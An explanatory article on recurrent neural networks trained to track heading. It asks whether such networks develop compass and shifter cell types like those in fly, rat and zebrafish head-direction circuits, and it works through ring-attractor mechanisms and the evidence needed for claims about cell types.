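# Functional cell types in recurrent networks trained to track heading, and what they reveal about the learned solution

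## Heading, recurrent networks and functional cell types

A recurrent neural network is an artificial network whose units feed their activity back to one another, so past activity can affect current activity. Researchers can train one solely to compute the direction an agent is facing from its starting direction and its turning speed since then. Brain circuits in rats, fish and flies do much the same job, and neuroscientists sort the neurons in them into classes, such as those that hold the current direction and those that update it when the animal turns. If an artificial network is trained only to correct its errors in direction, without such classes being built in, will its units still fall into classes that a neuroscientist would recognise, and would those classes explain how the network works?

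### The task

Heading, which neuroscientists also call head direction, is the direction an agent faces, measured as an angle from 0 to 360 degrees. It is a circular variable, so 359° and 1° are two degrees apart. Angular velocity is turning speed with a sign, positive for counterclockwise turns and negative for clockwise. An agent without landmarks can estimate its heading by adding up its turns, which is one form of path integration.

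In *Emergence of functional and structural properties of the head direction system* (2019), Cueva, Wang and colleagues simulated the task in steps of 25 milliseconds. The network receives the sine and cosine of the initial heading and the angular velocity at the current step. It should output the sine and cosine of the current heading. Using sine and cosine avoids a jump at 360°, because 359° and 1° have nearly the same values for both.

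Suppose an agent starts at 350° and turns for three steps.

| Step | Angular velocity | Turn in 25 ms | Heading afterwards | Correct outputs (sine, cosine) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | – | – | 350° | −0.17, 0.98 |
| 1 | +400°/s | +10° | 0° | 0.00, 1.00 |
| 2 | +200°/s | +5° | 5° | 0.09, 1.00 |
| 3 | −400°/s | −10° | 355° | −0.09, 1.00 |

The arithmetic is easy, but the task is difficult because it requires memory. At step 3 the velocity input is −400°/s. If the agent had been facing 100° at that moment, the correct answer for the same input would have been 90°. The answer depends on a running total that no input supplies, so the network has to keep track of it. In the set-up of Cueva and colleagues, a trial lasts 500 steps, or 12.5 seconds, at an average turning speed of about 100°/s. This adds up to more than three full circles of turning, some of it in each direction. They drew the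 velocities at random, gave them momentum so that the turns were smooth, and roughly matched their spread to that of real rats and flies.

### The network and its training

The network has 100 units. Each unit *i* has an internal value *x*, and its activity *r* depends on that value: *r* is zero when *x* is negative, and otherwise rises with *x* and levels off at 1. Written out for one 25-millisecond step, the update is

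$$x_i(t+1) = 0.9\,x_i(t) + 0.1\Big[\sum_j W^{\text{rec}}_{ij}\, r_j(t) + \sum_k W^{\text{in}}_{ik}\, I_k(t) + b_i + \xi_i(t)\Big]$$

The first sum adds up the activity of all the other units, each multiplied by the strength of its connection to unit *i* (positive for excitation, negative for inhibition). The second sum does the same for the three inputs. The term *b* is a constant bias for each unit, and ξ is random noise. The factors 0.9 and 0.1 come from the ratio of the 25-millisecond step to the unit's 250-millisecond time constant.

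A unit cut off from the rest of the network keeps only 0.9 of its value at each step, so less than 2% remains after one second, or 40 steps. No single unit can store a heading for 12 seconds, so the heading can last only if the units keep one another active through their recurrent connections.

Each output is a weighted sum of the units' activities. Training adjusts the recurrent connections, input connections, output weights and biases, about 10,500 numbers in all for a network of this size. The connection strengths start at random values. The network runs on many trials, and the error is the squared difference between its outputs and the correct sine and cosine, summed over all steps. Gradient descent calculates whether a slight increase in each number would raise or lower this error, shifts each number slightly in the direction that lowers it, and repeats. Cueva and colleagues used a variant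 that also accounts for the curvature of the error surface.

The error does not specify how any individual unit should behave or favour units that respond to heading, and the units start in no particular order, on a ring or otherwise. The designers' choices still affect training through the form of the inputs and outputs and through a penalty on high activity, which Cueva and colleagues added to represent the energy neurons use to fire.

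### Head direction cells and the fly's compass

The animal side of the comparison began with *Head-Direction Cells Recorded from the Postsubiculum in Freely Moving Rats* (Taube, Muller and Ranck, 1990). Taube and colleagues recorded 239 neurons from the postsubiculum, a brain region near the hippocampus, while rats searched for food pellets in a cylinder. Sixty-one were head direction cells, which fired rapidly only when the rat's head pointed in a particular direction. Each cell's firing fell off on either side of its preferred direction until it was almost silent outside a range of about 90°. The preferred direction stayed the same wherever the rat stood and whatever it was doing. It differed from cell to cell, and in the 24 cells measured most closely the preferred directions were spread evenly around the circle, so a population of such cells can represent any heading.

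In the fruit fly, researchers can watch the whole population at once. Seelig and Jayaraman (2015), in *Neural dynamics for landmark orientation and angular path integration*, held a fly's head still while it walked on a floating ball, and imaged neurons in the ellipsoid body, a doughnut-shaped structure in the middle of the brain. Biologists now call these cells EPG neurons, or compass neurons, and each covers one wedge of the ring. At any moment, a single patch of neighbouring wedges about 80° wide was active, and it moved around the ring as the fly turned. The position of this patch, called the activity bump, represents the fly's heading. In complete darkness, the bump still followed the fly's turns, but with an error that grew over time. When the fly stood still in the dark, the bump sometimes held its position for more than 30 seconds.

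Theorists had a model that would produce such a bump, the ring attractor. Khona and Fiete (2021), in *Attractor and integrator networks in the brain*, define the state of a system as the values of all its variables at one moment, which for a neural circuit are usually the activities of all its neurons. An attractor is a minimal set of states towards which all nearby states eventually flow. In a ring attractor, these states form a circle, with one state for each heading. Usually, neurons with similar preferred headings excite one another while inhibition spreads widely, so that one bump survives and suppresses the rest. The bump can rest at any heading if the pattern of connections is the same all the way round, but if the pattern is uneven enough, the circle breaks up and the bump can rest only at certain headings.

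*Learning accurate path integration in ring attractor models* (Vafidis, Owald and colleagues, 2022) points out that a network that tracks heading must be able to move the bump by the right amount, from any starting position and at every turning speed, as well as hold it still. Skaggs, Knierim and colleagues (1995) had proposed in *A Model of the Neural Basis of the Rat's Sense of Direction* that a separate set of "rotation" cells moves the bump. Each of these cells would fire only when the animal both faces a particular direction and turns a particular way, and they cited a few existing recordings of such cells in rats.

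The fly has a population of cells, the PEN neurons, that respond to turning. In *Angular velocity integration in a fly heading circuit*, Turner-Evans, Wegener and colleagues (2017) recorded from single PEN neurons in walking flies. Cells in the right half of the brain became more active during right turns and less active during left turns, and cells in the left half did the opposite. A cell's firing rate differed by an average of 5.6 spikes per second between fast turns in the two directions, though this varied widely from cell to cell. The same cells also responded to heading. PEN neurons send their output back to the EPG neurons, or compass neurons, with a small angular offset, which lets them move the bump of activity around. *Quantifying the cost of network computations to unpack structure-function relationships* (2026) notes that, in the known anatomy, the left and right groups provide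 balanced input to the compass neurons when the fly is at rest.

Researchers can now compare trained networks with detailed wiring maps of the fly compass circuit. *A connectome of the Drosophila central complex reveals network motifs* describes two types of PEN neuron, both in recurrent loops with the EPG neurons. In *Reconstruction differences rival individual differences in the fly compass connectome*, Yad and Nabila (2026) extracted the circuit from wiring maps of four flies. Including its supporting neurons, the circuit had between 409 and 434 cells.

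### Tuning curves and functional cell types

Terms such as "head direction cell" summarise a tuning curve, which gives the average activity of a neuron or artificial unit as a function of some variable. To make one, Taube and colleagues split the range of headings into bins, counted the spikes a cell fired while the rat's head pointed into each bin, and divided by the time the rat had spent there. The same procedure works for an artificial unit, with its activity in place of spikes.

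However, a curve for one variable can hide a unit's dependence on another. For example, if a unit is active only when the agent faces about 90° and is turning counterclockwise, its activity averaged over all angular velocities still peaks at 90°. Its heading curve can look just like that of a unit whose activity doesn't depend on turning. Telling them apart requires plotting activity for every combination of heading and angular velocity. On this map, the unit that doesn't depend on turning appears as a straight band across all velocities, while the other appears as a patch on the counterclockwise side.

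Joint tuning, often called "conjunctive" tuning in neuroscience, is a response that depends on two variables together. Turner-Evans and colleagues' maps of PEN neurons show clear joint tuning to heading and turning. Turning changed a cell's firing even when the fly faced away from the cell's preferred heading, but changed it more when the fly faced that heading. This interaction was much weaker in the cells' membrane voltage than in their spikes, which suggests that part of the joint tuning arises inside individual neurons.

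A functional cell type is a class of neurons or units defined by what they respond to, regardless of their shape, position or genes. The two most important types in a network that tracks heading are compass units and shifter units. Compass units respond to heading, and their activity changes little with angular velocity. Shifter units also respond to heading, but their activity rises during turns in one direction.

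In animals, researchers can check functional types against anatomy, and the match varies. Preston-Ferrer, Coletta and colleagues (2016), in *Anatomical organization of presubicular head-direction circuits*, found that heading responses in the rat presubiculum came mainly from the pyramidal cells of a single layer, while one kind of inhibitory neuron there responded weakly to heading and more clearly to angular velocity. In the fly, the EPG neurons and the left and right PEN neurons form anatomically separate rings. The zebrafish compass appeared to be one ring without shifter neurons until Mei, Lavian and colleagues (2026), in *A multi-ring shifter network computes head direction in zebrafish*, identified two populations of them by their tuning, mixed in with the other cells.

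An artificial network like the one described above is a more extreme case than the zebrafish. All its units obey the same equation, and each can connect to every other. Researchers can check a label only against the responses and connections that training has produced, because the network has no independent anatomy.

### Tuned, distinct, causal

A researcher who reports compass and shifter units in a trained network could be claiming any of three things, and they need different evidence.

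The weakest claim is that units are tuned, meaning that their activity varies with heading, or with heading and angular velocity together. A tuning map is enough to show this if it is checked against chance, for example with shuffled data, as Turner-Evans and colleagues did. But some tuning is unavoidable in a network that solves the task. Its outputs are weighted sums of the units' activities, and these sums follow the sine and cosine of heading, so at least some units must vary with heading, whatever the mechanism. Angular velocity feeds directly into the units through the input connections. Finding that units respond to these variables is therefore weak evidence about how the network combines them.

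The claim that the units form distinct classes, with few cases in between, needs separate evidence. Sensitivity to turning could just as well vary smoothly from unit to unit, and the boundary between "compass" and "shifter" units would then be the researcher's choice. Mei and colleagues found that even in the fly's compass, about half of the EPG regions they analysed became more active as the fly turned faster, in either direction. PEN neurons differ because they favour one direction over the other, so a test for units "little affected by angular velocity" should specify whether it measures the effect of turning speed or direction. Classes can also leave out most cells. Taube and colleagues could not place 142 of their 239 neurons (59%) in either of the two classes they had defined, and one of those 142 responded weakly but reliably to heading.

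The strongest claim about these cell types is a causal one, that compass units hold the heading and shifter units update it. Tuning cannot establish this, because a unit may be tuned to heading only because it receives a copy of the signal, even if its output has no effect on the network's heading estimate. Heading tuning also cannot distinguish the shifter model from other mechanisms. Mei and colleagues describe an alternative in which turning speed changes the strength of the connections within a single ring, and that ring would also contain many cells tuned to heading.

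Causal evidence for what a cell type does requires intervening on it. Turner-Evans and colleagues blocked the output of PEN neurons and found that EPG population activity depended on it. In *Neural circuit mechanisms for steering control in walking Drosophila* (2025), briefly stimulating one type of PEN neuron made the bump jump to a new position, and the fly typically turned soon afterwards to compensate. *Coordination through Inhibition* reports that flies lose different parts of their memory for orientation depending on whether experimenters disrupt the circuit that stabilises the bump or the one that updates it. The counterpart in an artificial network is a lesion, in which researchers set chosen units or connections to zero and see what the network can no longer do.

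There can also be evidence for distinct classes of units without evidence for their causal roles, and vice versa. Two groups of units might separate cleanly on a tuning map even though the network tracks heading equally well without one of them. Or silencing the most velocity-sensitive units might stop the network from updating its heading even though velocity sensitivity varies continuously across the population, so there is no distinct shifter class.

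## How fixed connections can turn velocity into heading

To track heading, a network that has fixed connections and stores its heading on a circle must have some units that respond jointly to heading and angular velocity, but the task doesn't require those units to form a separate class.

### Why the network must multiply velocity by heading

The network that Cueva and colleagues trained outputs the heading θ as a cosine and a sine, which together give a point on a circle. When the agent turns at angular velocity ω, this point has to move as follows:

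$$\frac{d}{dt}(\cos\theta,\ \sin\theta) = \omega\,(-\sin\theta,\ \cos\theta)$$

The right-hand side is a product of velocity and a quantity that depends on heading, so the same velocity input can require opposite changes in the output. For example, when an agent turns counterclockwise, the sine of its heading has to rise if it starts at 0° and fall if it starts at 180°.

A linear network, in which the effects of different inputs add up, cannot do this. If it receives the same sequence of turns twice, starting once at 0° and once at 180°, the two headings stay opposite, so the correct outputs of the two runs always sum to zero. Each output is the sum of a part due to the starting heading, a part due to the turns and a part due to the biases. The starting inputs for 0° and 180° are also opposite, so their parts cancel when the runs are added, leaving twice the contribution of the turns and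 biases. For the outputs to be correct, this remainder has to be zero for every possible sequence of turns, so the turns can have no effect on the output, however many units the network has.

Cueva and colleagues' network avoids this limit because its units are nonlinear. Velocity is still added to each unit's input through a fixed weight, but a unit's activity is zero whenever its internal value is below zero. Suppose a unit's internal value is 0.3 when the agent faces the unit's preferred heading and −0.5 when it faces the opposite way, and that a certain counterclockwise turn adds 0.2. At the preferred heading, the turn raises the unit's activity from 0.29 to 0.46. At the opposite heading, the internal value only rises to −0.3, so the activity stays at zero. The effect of the turn therefore depends on the heading, which makes the unit jointly tuned to heading and velocity.

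In a network of such threshold units, the active units behave almost like a linear system until a unit switches on or off. *Maintaining and updating accurate internal representations of continuous variables* analyses small heading networks in a similar way, and describes integrating angular velocity as a nonlinear computation that several linear subsystems perform together.

At least some units need this joint tuning, because the network could not move its activity pattern around the circle if every unit's activity were just a heading term plus a velocity term. The input each unit received from the others would then also be a sum of two such terms. The heading term would be the same whether the agent was turning or still, and when the agent is still, that term holds the pattern in place. The velocity term would push the unit's activity in the same direction at every heading.

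This argument assumes that the network returns to the same state after a full turn. A network could instead store the total angle turned as a position along a line, so that a full turn plus ten degrees is stored as 370°, and use thresholds to convert the total into a sine and cosine. Updating this total only requires addition, so the units that store it would not need joint tuning. But a unit's activity in Cueva and colleagues' network cannot exceed 1, so enough turning in one direction would exceed the largest total the network can store, a limit that a circular representation does not have.

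The same reasoning extends to estimating position. Gao, Xie and colleagues (2021), in *On Path Integration of Grid Cells*, represent an animal's position as a vector with many components and its movement as a transformation of that vector. They show that path integration requires these transformations to combine in the same way as the movements. For heading, applying the transformation for a 10° turn and then the one for a 20° turn must have the same effect as applying the one for a 30° turn.

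### Joint tuning without separate classes

The argument above doesn't say how many units must have joint tuning, how strong it must be in each, or whether the units fall into groups. A hand-built model in *Cognitive Mapping Based on Conjunctive Representations of Space and Movement* shows that they need not form groups at all. Each unit has a preferred heading θ and a preferred angular velocity ν, and the units cover all combinations of the two, like points on a sheet. The connection from a unit (θ′, ν′) to a unit (θ, ν) has strength

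$$J = J_0 + J_1\cos(\theta-\theta'-\nu')\,\cos\big(\lambda(\nu-\nu')\big)$$

where *J*₀ is a uniform inhibition, *J*₁ sets the strength of the interaction and λ sets how narrowly units are tuned to velocity. The first cosine is largest when θ equals θ′ + ν′, so a unit most strongly excites units that lie ahead of it by its own preferred velocity. A bump of activity among units that prefer fast counterclockwise turns therefore moves quickly counterclockwise, and a bump among units with ν near zero stays almost still.

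In this model, single units near ν = 0 would resemble compass units and those towards either end of the range would resemble shifter units, with others at every stage in between. If a trained network does contain distinct compass and shifter classes, the need for joint tuning can't explain the gap between them. The gap would have to come from the training, the architecture or the way researchers sorted the units.

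### Moving a bump with two populations

The simplest version of the shifter mechanism needs only a few lines of trigonometry. Let *x* be the angle between a unit's preferred heading and the centre of the activity bump, with positive *x* on the counterclockwise side, and suppose the activity of the compass units follows cos *x*. (Activity here is relative to a baseline, so it can be negative.) Each of two shifter populations copies this bump, but one is stronger during counterclockwise turns and the other during clockwise turns:

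$$\text{CCW shifters: } (1+k\omega)\cos x \qquad\qquad \text{CW shifters: } (1-k\omega)\cos x$$

The constant *k*, measured in seconds, sets how strongly velocity affects the shifters. The counterclockwise shifters send their output to compass units an angle δ further counterclockwise, and the clockwise shifters send theirs δ further clockwise. A compass unit at *x* therefore receives

$$(1+k\omega)\cos(x-\delta)+(1-k\omega)\cos(x+\delta)=2\cos\delta\cos x+2k\omega\sin\delta\sin x$$

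The cos *x* term has the same shape as the bump and sustains it. The sin *x* term appears only when the agent turns. During a counterclockwise turn, it excites the units ahead of the bump and inhibits those behind it. The connections stay fixed, but the input now has the heading-dependent direction the task requires.

To find the speed, suppose that the overall strength of these connections is set so that the cos *x* term exactly replaces the activity that leaks away. This means multiplying the input by 1/(2 cos δ), which turns it into cos *x* + *k*ω tan δ sin *x*. If the compass units have time constant τ and activity *a*, then

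$$\tau\frac{da}{dt}=-\cos x+\cos x+k\omega\tan\delta\,\sin x=k\omega\tan\delta\,\sin x$$

A cosine bump that moves at speed *v* without changing shape has *da/dt* = *v* sin *x*. Matching the two expressions gives

$$v=\frac{k\omega\tan\delta}{\tau}$$

The bump moves at the same speed as the agent when *k* tan δ = τ. With the 250-millisecond time constant that Cueva and colleagues used, one solution is δ = 45° and *k* = 0.25 seconds. If the agent turns counterclockwise at 0.8 radians per second (about 46°/s), *k*ω is 0.2, so the counterclockwise shifters rise to 1.2 times their resting strength and the clockwise shifters fall to 0.8 times theirs. The input to the compass units becomes cos *x* + 0.2 sin *x*, which peaks 11° ahead of the bump. The bump moves towards this peak but never reaches it, because the shifters copy each new bump position and send back input that peaks ahead of it. The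 bump therefore moves at 0.2/0.25 = 0.8 radians per second, the same speed as the agent.

| Turning speed | CCW shifters | CW shifters | Bump speed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.0 | 1.0 | 0 |
| 0.8 rad/s (46°/s) | 1.2 | 0.8 | 0.8 rad/s |
| 2 rad/s (115°/s) | 1.5 | 0.5 | 2 rad/s |
| 4 rad/s (229°/s) | 2.0 | 0 | 4 rad/s |
| 6 rad/s (344°/s) | 2.5 | 0 | 4 rad/s, if the bump's height stays fixed |

At 4 radians per second, the clockwise shifters reach zero and can't go any lower. The counterclockwise shifters then control the bump alone, and strengthening them makes their input larger without moving its peak further ahead. *A theory of neural integration in the head-direction system* (Hahnloser, Xie and Seung, 2001) derives the same limit, (tan δ)/τ, for a related network with two rings, and concludes that networks with slow synapses need offsets close to 90° to follow fast turns. Cueva and colleagues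 mapped the tuning of their trained units at speeds up to 550°/s. With a time constant of 250 milliseconds, following a turn that fast would require an offset of at least 67°.

The formula also shows how strong the joint tuning has to be. To keep up with a turn, each population must change by a fraction τω/tan δ. At 100°/s, with a 45° offset, this is 44% for a time constant of 250 milliseconds but only 3.5% for one of 20 milliseconds. Slow units therefore make shifters easier to see on a tuning map, and a trained network with slow units could show stronger joint tuning than a faster circuit that uses the same mechanism.

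Some assumptions in this illustrative calculation matter more than others. The result depends fairly little on the cosine shape. *Multiple bumps can enhance robustness to noise in continuous attractor networks* shows that for bumps of other shapes, when the offset is small, the speed is still proportional to the velocity signal times the offset, divided by the time constant. Independent noise in each neuron leaves the average speed unchanged. Treating the compass units as linear is also reasonable if the circuit's total activity stays constant. *Theoretical principles explain the structure of the insect head direction circuit* shows that a heading circuit behaves linearly under that condition. The essential nonlinearity in the calculation is in the shifters, where velocity multiplies the bump.

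Assuming that the shifters copy the bump instantly has a larger effect. In Cueva and colleagues' network, the shifters would be as slow as every other unit, so they would copy an out-of-date bump. In the example above, this delay would make the bump move at only half the correct speed during slow turns. Training could compensate with a larger *k* or δ. The compass units could also sustain part of the bump through their own connections, but the shifters would then supply a smaller share of the input. If they supplied half, they would have to respond twice as strongly to velocity to move the bump at the same speed.

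### Three hand-built designs

Theorists proposed several circuits of this kind long before anyone trained a network on the task. Skaggs and colleagues used three rings: head direction cells, which correspond to compass units, and left and right rotation cells, which correspond to shifters. Strong connections among the head direction cells maintain the bump. Each rotation cell receives excitation from the head direction cell at the same point on the ring and from the vestibular system, which senses head movements. Because of its threshold, the cell fires only when both inputs arrive together. A right rotation cell then excites the head direction cells just to its right. The bump moves to the right, a new set of rotation cells becomes active, and the cycle continues as long as the animal turns. Skaggs and colleagues expected the circuit to work only over a limited range of turning speeds.

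These rotation cells are silent when the animal is still, whereas the two shifter populations in the calculation above are equally active at rest and cancel each other out. A single population that switches on only during turns adds an input proportional to cos(*x* − δ). Part of this input moves the bump, but for offsets under 90° the rest makes it taller, so the head direction cells' own connections have to limit its height. In a balanced pair, one population's activity rises as the other's falls, and the bump's height doesn't change. Lesions could distinguish the two versions, because removing one population while the agent is still should leave the bump in place in Skaggs and colleagues' version but make it drift in the balanced version.

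Shifters can move the bump through inhibition instead of by exciting the units ahead of it. In *Angular Path Integration by Moving "Hill of Activity"*, Song and Wang (2005) simulated one ring of excitatory heading cells and two rings of inhibitory cells, with 1,024 spiking neurons in each ring. The heading cells did not excite one another, because anatomists had found little sign of such connections in the part of the rat brain that seems to generate the heading signal. The inhibitory cells acted as shifters and connected most strongly to heading cells 110° to one side. Under cosine tuning, inhibition that peaks 110° to the right has the same effect as excitation that peaks 70° to the left, apart from a uniform change in input. Two networks can therefore move the bump in the same way even if their shifters' connections have opposite signs and point in opposite directions.

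In 2002, Xie, Hahnloser and Seung analysed a network with no compass population, only two shifter rings that hold the bump together and move it when one ring becomes more active than the other. In their earlier paper on the same architecture, Hahnloser and colleagues showed that such a network could still provide a steady heading signal, because averaging the activity of the two rings removes the information about turning direction and leaves tuning curves that resemble those of head direction cells in the rat postsubiculum. They also found that the bump's speed was proportional to the velocity input over a wide range only when connections within a ring and between the rings varied with heading by equal amounts. Small departures made the bump respond too weakly or too strongly to fast turns.

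A unit that averages the two shifter rings would be classified as a compass unit by its tuning, but the network can hold its heading without it. In Mei and colleagues' model of the zebrafish compass, for example, two inhibitory shifter rings drive a third ring that serves only as a readout.

The third design is the single ring whose connection strengths change with turning speed, which Zhang proposed in 1996. Mei and colleagues write its rule as

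$$W(\theta,t)=W_0(\theta)-\tau\,\omega(t)\,\frac{dW_0(\theta)}{d\theta}$$

where θ is the difference between two units' preferred headings and *W*₀ is the symmetrical pattern of connections that holds the bump still. The added term makes the connections lopsided in proportion to angular velocity, and the bump moves at exactly the right speed without changing shape. *Equilibrium States and Their Stability in the Head-Direction Ring Network* applied a rule of this type to a simulated ring of 500 cells and shifted activity patterns with either one or two peaks. In Zhang's version, the cells respond only to heading. This does not contradict the argument for joint tuning, which assumed fixed connections, because here the connections do the multiplying.

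If *W*₀ is a cosine, Zhang's rule gives cos θ + τω sin θ. When *k* tan δ equals τ, this is the same pattern that the two shifter populations produced above. Shifters that respond instantly and have fixed connections therefore affect the compass units in the same way as connections that change with velocity, at least until one shifter population falls silent.

Theorists disagree about whether brains could use changing connections. Song and Wang rejected the idea as biologically implausible because the connections would have to change instantly. Mei and colleagues took it more seriously because neurons in both flies and zebrafish can directly alter the output of other neurons' connections. *A computational model for angular velocity integration in a locust heading circuit* describes a recent model of the desert locust in which angular velocity neurons modify the connections between heading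 neurons. However, the recordings that Mei and colleagues analysed from both the fly and the zebrafish favoured shifters.

A plain recurrent network like Cueva and colleagues' cannot implement Zhang's rule directly, because its connections are fixed once training ends and velocity arrives only as an added input. It can implement either shifter design, or something between them. The task does not require a separate compass population, so if compass units appear, they reflect which workable solution the training found.

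Trained shifters also don't have to follow the (1 ± *k*ω) pattern. Mei and colleagues showed that the two populations don't have to change by equal and opposite amounts, as long as the difference in activity between them is proportional to angular velocity. For example, both can become more active during fast turns in either direction, with one rising more than the other. They tested 2,986 simulated networks with one, two or three rings, in which turning speed also affected overall activity. Of these, 634 tracked angular velocity accurately, and in 579 of those the average firing rate rose with speed.

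### The cheapest way to move a bump

Another approach is to start with a ring that can hold a bump and calculate which external input would move it with the least effort. *Quantifying the cost of network computations to unpack structure-function relationships* did this in July 2026 using control theory, the mathematics of steering a system with outside inputs. It defines the cost of a change in activity as the total squared input needed to produce it:

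$$C=\int_0^T \lVert \mathbf{u}(t)\rVert^2\,dt$$

where **u** is the set of inputs to all the neurons and *T* is the time allowed. The model was a ring attractor of 25 neurons, with a little random noise in the connections and no shifters. Any neuron could receive any input, so the calculation was free to find patterns that no known circuit produces.

The cost of a change depends on how the ring reacts to it. In a network with symmetrical connections, activity can be broken down into patterns that each grow or fade at their own rate λ, and pushing the network along one of them costs

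$$\frac{2\lambda}{e^{2\lambda T}-1}$$

With *T* = 1, producing a pattern that fades at a rate of 10 (λ = −10) takes 20 units of control energy, while producing one that neither grows nor fades takes 1. Rotating the bump takes little energy because a ring attractor can hold it at any heading. In the simulated ring, one pattern took far less energy than all the others, and it matched the change in activity produced by a small rotation. Making the whole bump taller or shorter took the most energy.

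The analysis also calculated the best input for rotating the bump by five neurons, or 72°. The solution increased input to neurons ahead of the bump and decreased input to those behind it. For a cosine bump, this is the sin *x* pattern derived above. Two shifter populations would provide the same pattern if they were balanced at rest and turning strengthened one and weakened the other, as in the fly.

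This agreement supports the balanced design, but the ease of rotation isn't evidence about the fly specifically. The paper's proof shows that rotation is the easiest change for any ring of this kind, because the bump can rest at every heading. The method also approximates the network as linear around one position of the bump, which is less reliable for a 72° rotation than for a small one. The paper trained artificial recurrent networks only on decision-making tasks, so it didn't test whether training on heading produces the same input pattern. Even if such training did, the pattern could come from two distinct shifter populations or from a continuous range of jointly tuned units, because the compass units would receive the same total input either way.

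## What one trained heading network contained

Cueva and colleagues claimed at the machine-learning conference ICLR in 2020 that training produces separate compass and shifter classes. Most of their evidence comes from one trained network. In theory, a network with fixed connections could instead track heading with two shifter populations and no compass units, or with a continuous range of jointly tuned units.

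### The training run

Cueva and colleagues used the 100-unit network and 500-step trials already described. The units' activity function was a rectified tanh, *r* = max(0, tanh *x*), which sets negative values to zero. Units could not connect to themselves. A unit with a strong enough excitatory self-connection could switch on and stay on on its own, so this rule forces the network to spread its memory over several units.

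The penalty on activity was proportional to the sum of the units' squared activities. Cueva and colleagues trained mainly with the Hessian-free algorithm, which uses curvature, but reported similar results with Adam, a more common method that uses only gradients.

The angular velocity at each step, in radians per step, was 0.8 times its previous value plus 0.03 times a random number from a normal distribution with a standard deviation of 1. These velocities have a standard deviation of 0.03/√(1 − 0.8²) = 0.05 radians per step, or about 115°/s.

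Cai, Liu and Liu (2025), in *Encoding of interdependent features of head direction and angular head velocity*, trained a network with Cueva and colleagues' code and described the schedule in more detail. For the first 10 steps of a trial, the network received the sine and cosine of the starting heading and no velocity. After that, the heading inputs were zero and the network received only velocity. In half of the trials, the agent could stand still for up to a third of the time. The network therefore had to hold a heading as well as update it, which compass units and shifters, respectively, are thought to do.

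### Compass units and shifters

After training, 12 of the 100 units had essentially no activity and no influence on the network, so Cueva and colleagues left them out of the analysis. They sorted the 88 active units by how strongly each responded to heading and to angular velocity, and found three groups: compass units, counterclockwise shifters and clockwise shifters. A t-SNE embedding, which places units with similar activity close together, also separated the three groups.

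Within each group, the preferred headings covered the circle roughly evenly, so any one group could have represented every heading. Cueva and colleagues plotted a tuning map for every unit but did not state how many units each group contained.

During turns, the preferred headings of both compass units and shifters moved in the direction of the turn. In shifters, the height of the tuning curve also changed with the turn's direction, and the response to angular velocity was graded and varied a lot from unit to unit.

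If a unit's preferred heading shifts clockwise during a clockwise turn, its activity lags behind the true heading, because the agent passes the unit's usual preferred heading before the unit is most active. For example, a lag of 100 milliseconds would shift the peak by 10° at a turning speed of 100°/s. Some lag is unsurprising in a network of slow units.

Cueva and colleagues compared these shifts with recordings from rats, in which heading tuning also depends on turning. But Blair and Sharp (1995), whom they cite, found that head direction cells in the anterior thalamus slightly anticipate the heading, so during turns the tuning peaks of these cells shift in the opposite direction from those of the network's units.

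Cueva and colleagues acknowledged that the rest of their comparison with animals was also mostly qualitative. They re-analysed Peyrache and colleagues' recordings from the anterodorsal nucleus of the thalamus and found neurons that, like the network's compass units, responded to heading but not to angular velocity. They matched the two groups of shifters to the fly neurons on the left and right sides of the protocerebral bridge, where the PEN neurons are. They described the evidence for weak velocity tuning in the fly's compass neurons as preliminary.

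The range of the tuning maps also affects which units count as insensitive to velocity. The maps ran from −550°/s to 550°/s, and 550°/s is almost five standard deviations from the mean training velocity. Speeds above 230°/s take up more than half of each map but occurred in fewer than 5% of training steps. A unit whose activity stays flat across the whole map meets a demanding standard for insensitivity to velocity. But a unit that resembled a compass unit at ordinary speeds could still look like a shifter because of its behaviour at speeds that were rare in training.

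### The same network before training

To check that the tuning came from training, Cueva and colleagues mapped the network's 100 units in their initial, randomly connected state. None had pronounced joint tuning to heading and velocity, even though the plots gave each unit its own colour scale to bring out faint variation. The check matters because Sederberg and Nemenman had argued in 2019 that randomly connected networks can produce selective units without training. Cueva and colleagues replied that their task was harder than the simple classification in that study, because the network had to update a heading and store it.

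The control rules out the possibility that the classes were already visible in the random connections and that training only adjusted the outputs. But it is a fairly easy test to pass. If the random connections cannot sustain activity, the starting heading fades from the network within about a second. For the rest of the trial the units carry no information about heading, so they can't have heading tuning, joint or otherwise. The control therefore shows that this network had to learn to track heading before such tuning could appear, but not whether a network that tracks heading in some other way would have the same classes.

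### Slow and fast turning

Cueva and colleagues also trained networks on slower and faster turns by varying the size of the random velocity changes. For each unit, they measured the slope of its activity against angular velocity at its preferred heading. Training on slow turns produced more compass units, which responded strongly to heading and barely to velocity, while training on fast turns produced more units that had steep slopes and resembled shifters.

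They explained this as a division of resources. A network trained mostly on slow turns benefits from using more units to hold the bump steady, while one trained on fast turns needs more units to move it. They suggested that differences in turning speed might explain some of the differences between species' heading systems.

The two-population model from the previous section suggests why fast turns could need more shifters. The push the shifters must supply grows with turning speed, from about 9% of the bump's height at 20°/s to 175% at 400°/s in a network this slow. Because each unit's activity has a limited range, each shifter can supply only a limited push through connections of a given strength. The penalty on squared activity also favors spreading the push across more units. One unit with an activity of 0.8 contributes 0.64 to the sum of squares, whereas four units with an activity of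 0.2 contribute 0.16 in total and supply the same push if their connections are equally strong. However, fast turns don't strictly require more shifters, because training could also strengthen the shifters' connections, which the error function doesn't penalize.

The mix of compass units and shifters changed with the turning speeds in training, even though the equation for updating heading is the same at every speed. The ratio of compass units to shifters therefore describes a network trained on a particular set of movements, and comparing it with the ratio in an animal makes sense only if the turning speeds match. The change in proportions also isn't evidence of distinct classes, because a fixed cut-off would put more units in the shifter class if fast turns made most units somewhat more sensitive to velocity.

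The effect went in the same direction from slow to medium to fast turns, so it is less likely to be an accident of training. But Cueva and colleagues did not report repeated runs at each speed, so there is no measure of how much the proportions vary between networks trained on the same turns.

They also did not report how well each network handled the speeds used to train the others. Hawes and Nolan (2026), in *High-rank connectivity scaffolds support precision and generalisation in recurrent neural networks*, found that such tests can reveal parts of a solution that are otherwise hard to see. They trained 162 networks to stop at a particular place on a track using a speed signal, through reinforcement learning, in which a network learns from rewards. Individual units typically responded to both location and speed. Hawes and Nolan split the recurrent connections into separate patterns, ordered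 from strongest to weakest. In a representative network, the five strongest patterns were enough to earn more than 75% of the rewards at the training speeds. At unfamiliar speeds, the network needed more than 128 patterns to stop in the right place without a cue, because the weaker ones corrected errors that depended on speed. Similarly, units in heading networks that seem to contribute little at familiar turning speeds might matter at others.

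### Design choices that could favour the outcome

Cueva and colleagues reported varying only the turning speed and the training method. They kept the activity function, the penalty, the form of the velocity input and the targets the same, and any of these could have made compass units and shifters more likely to appear.

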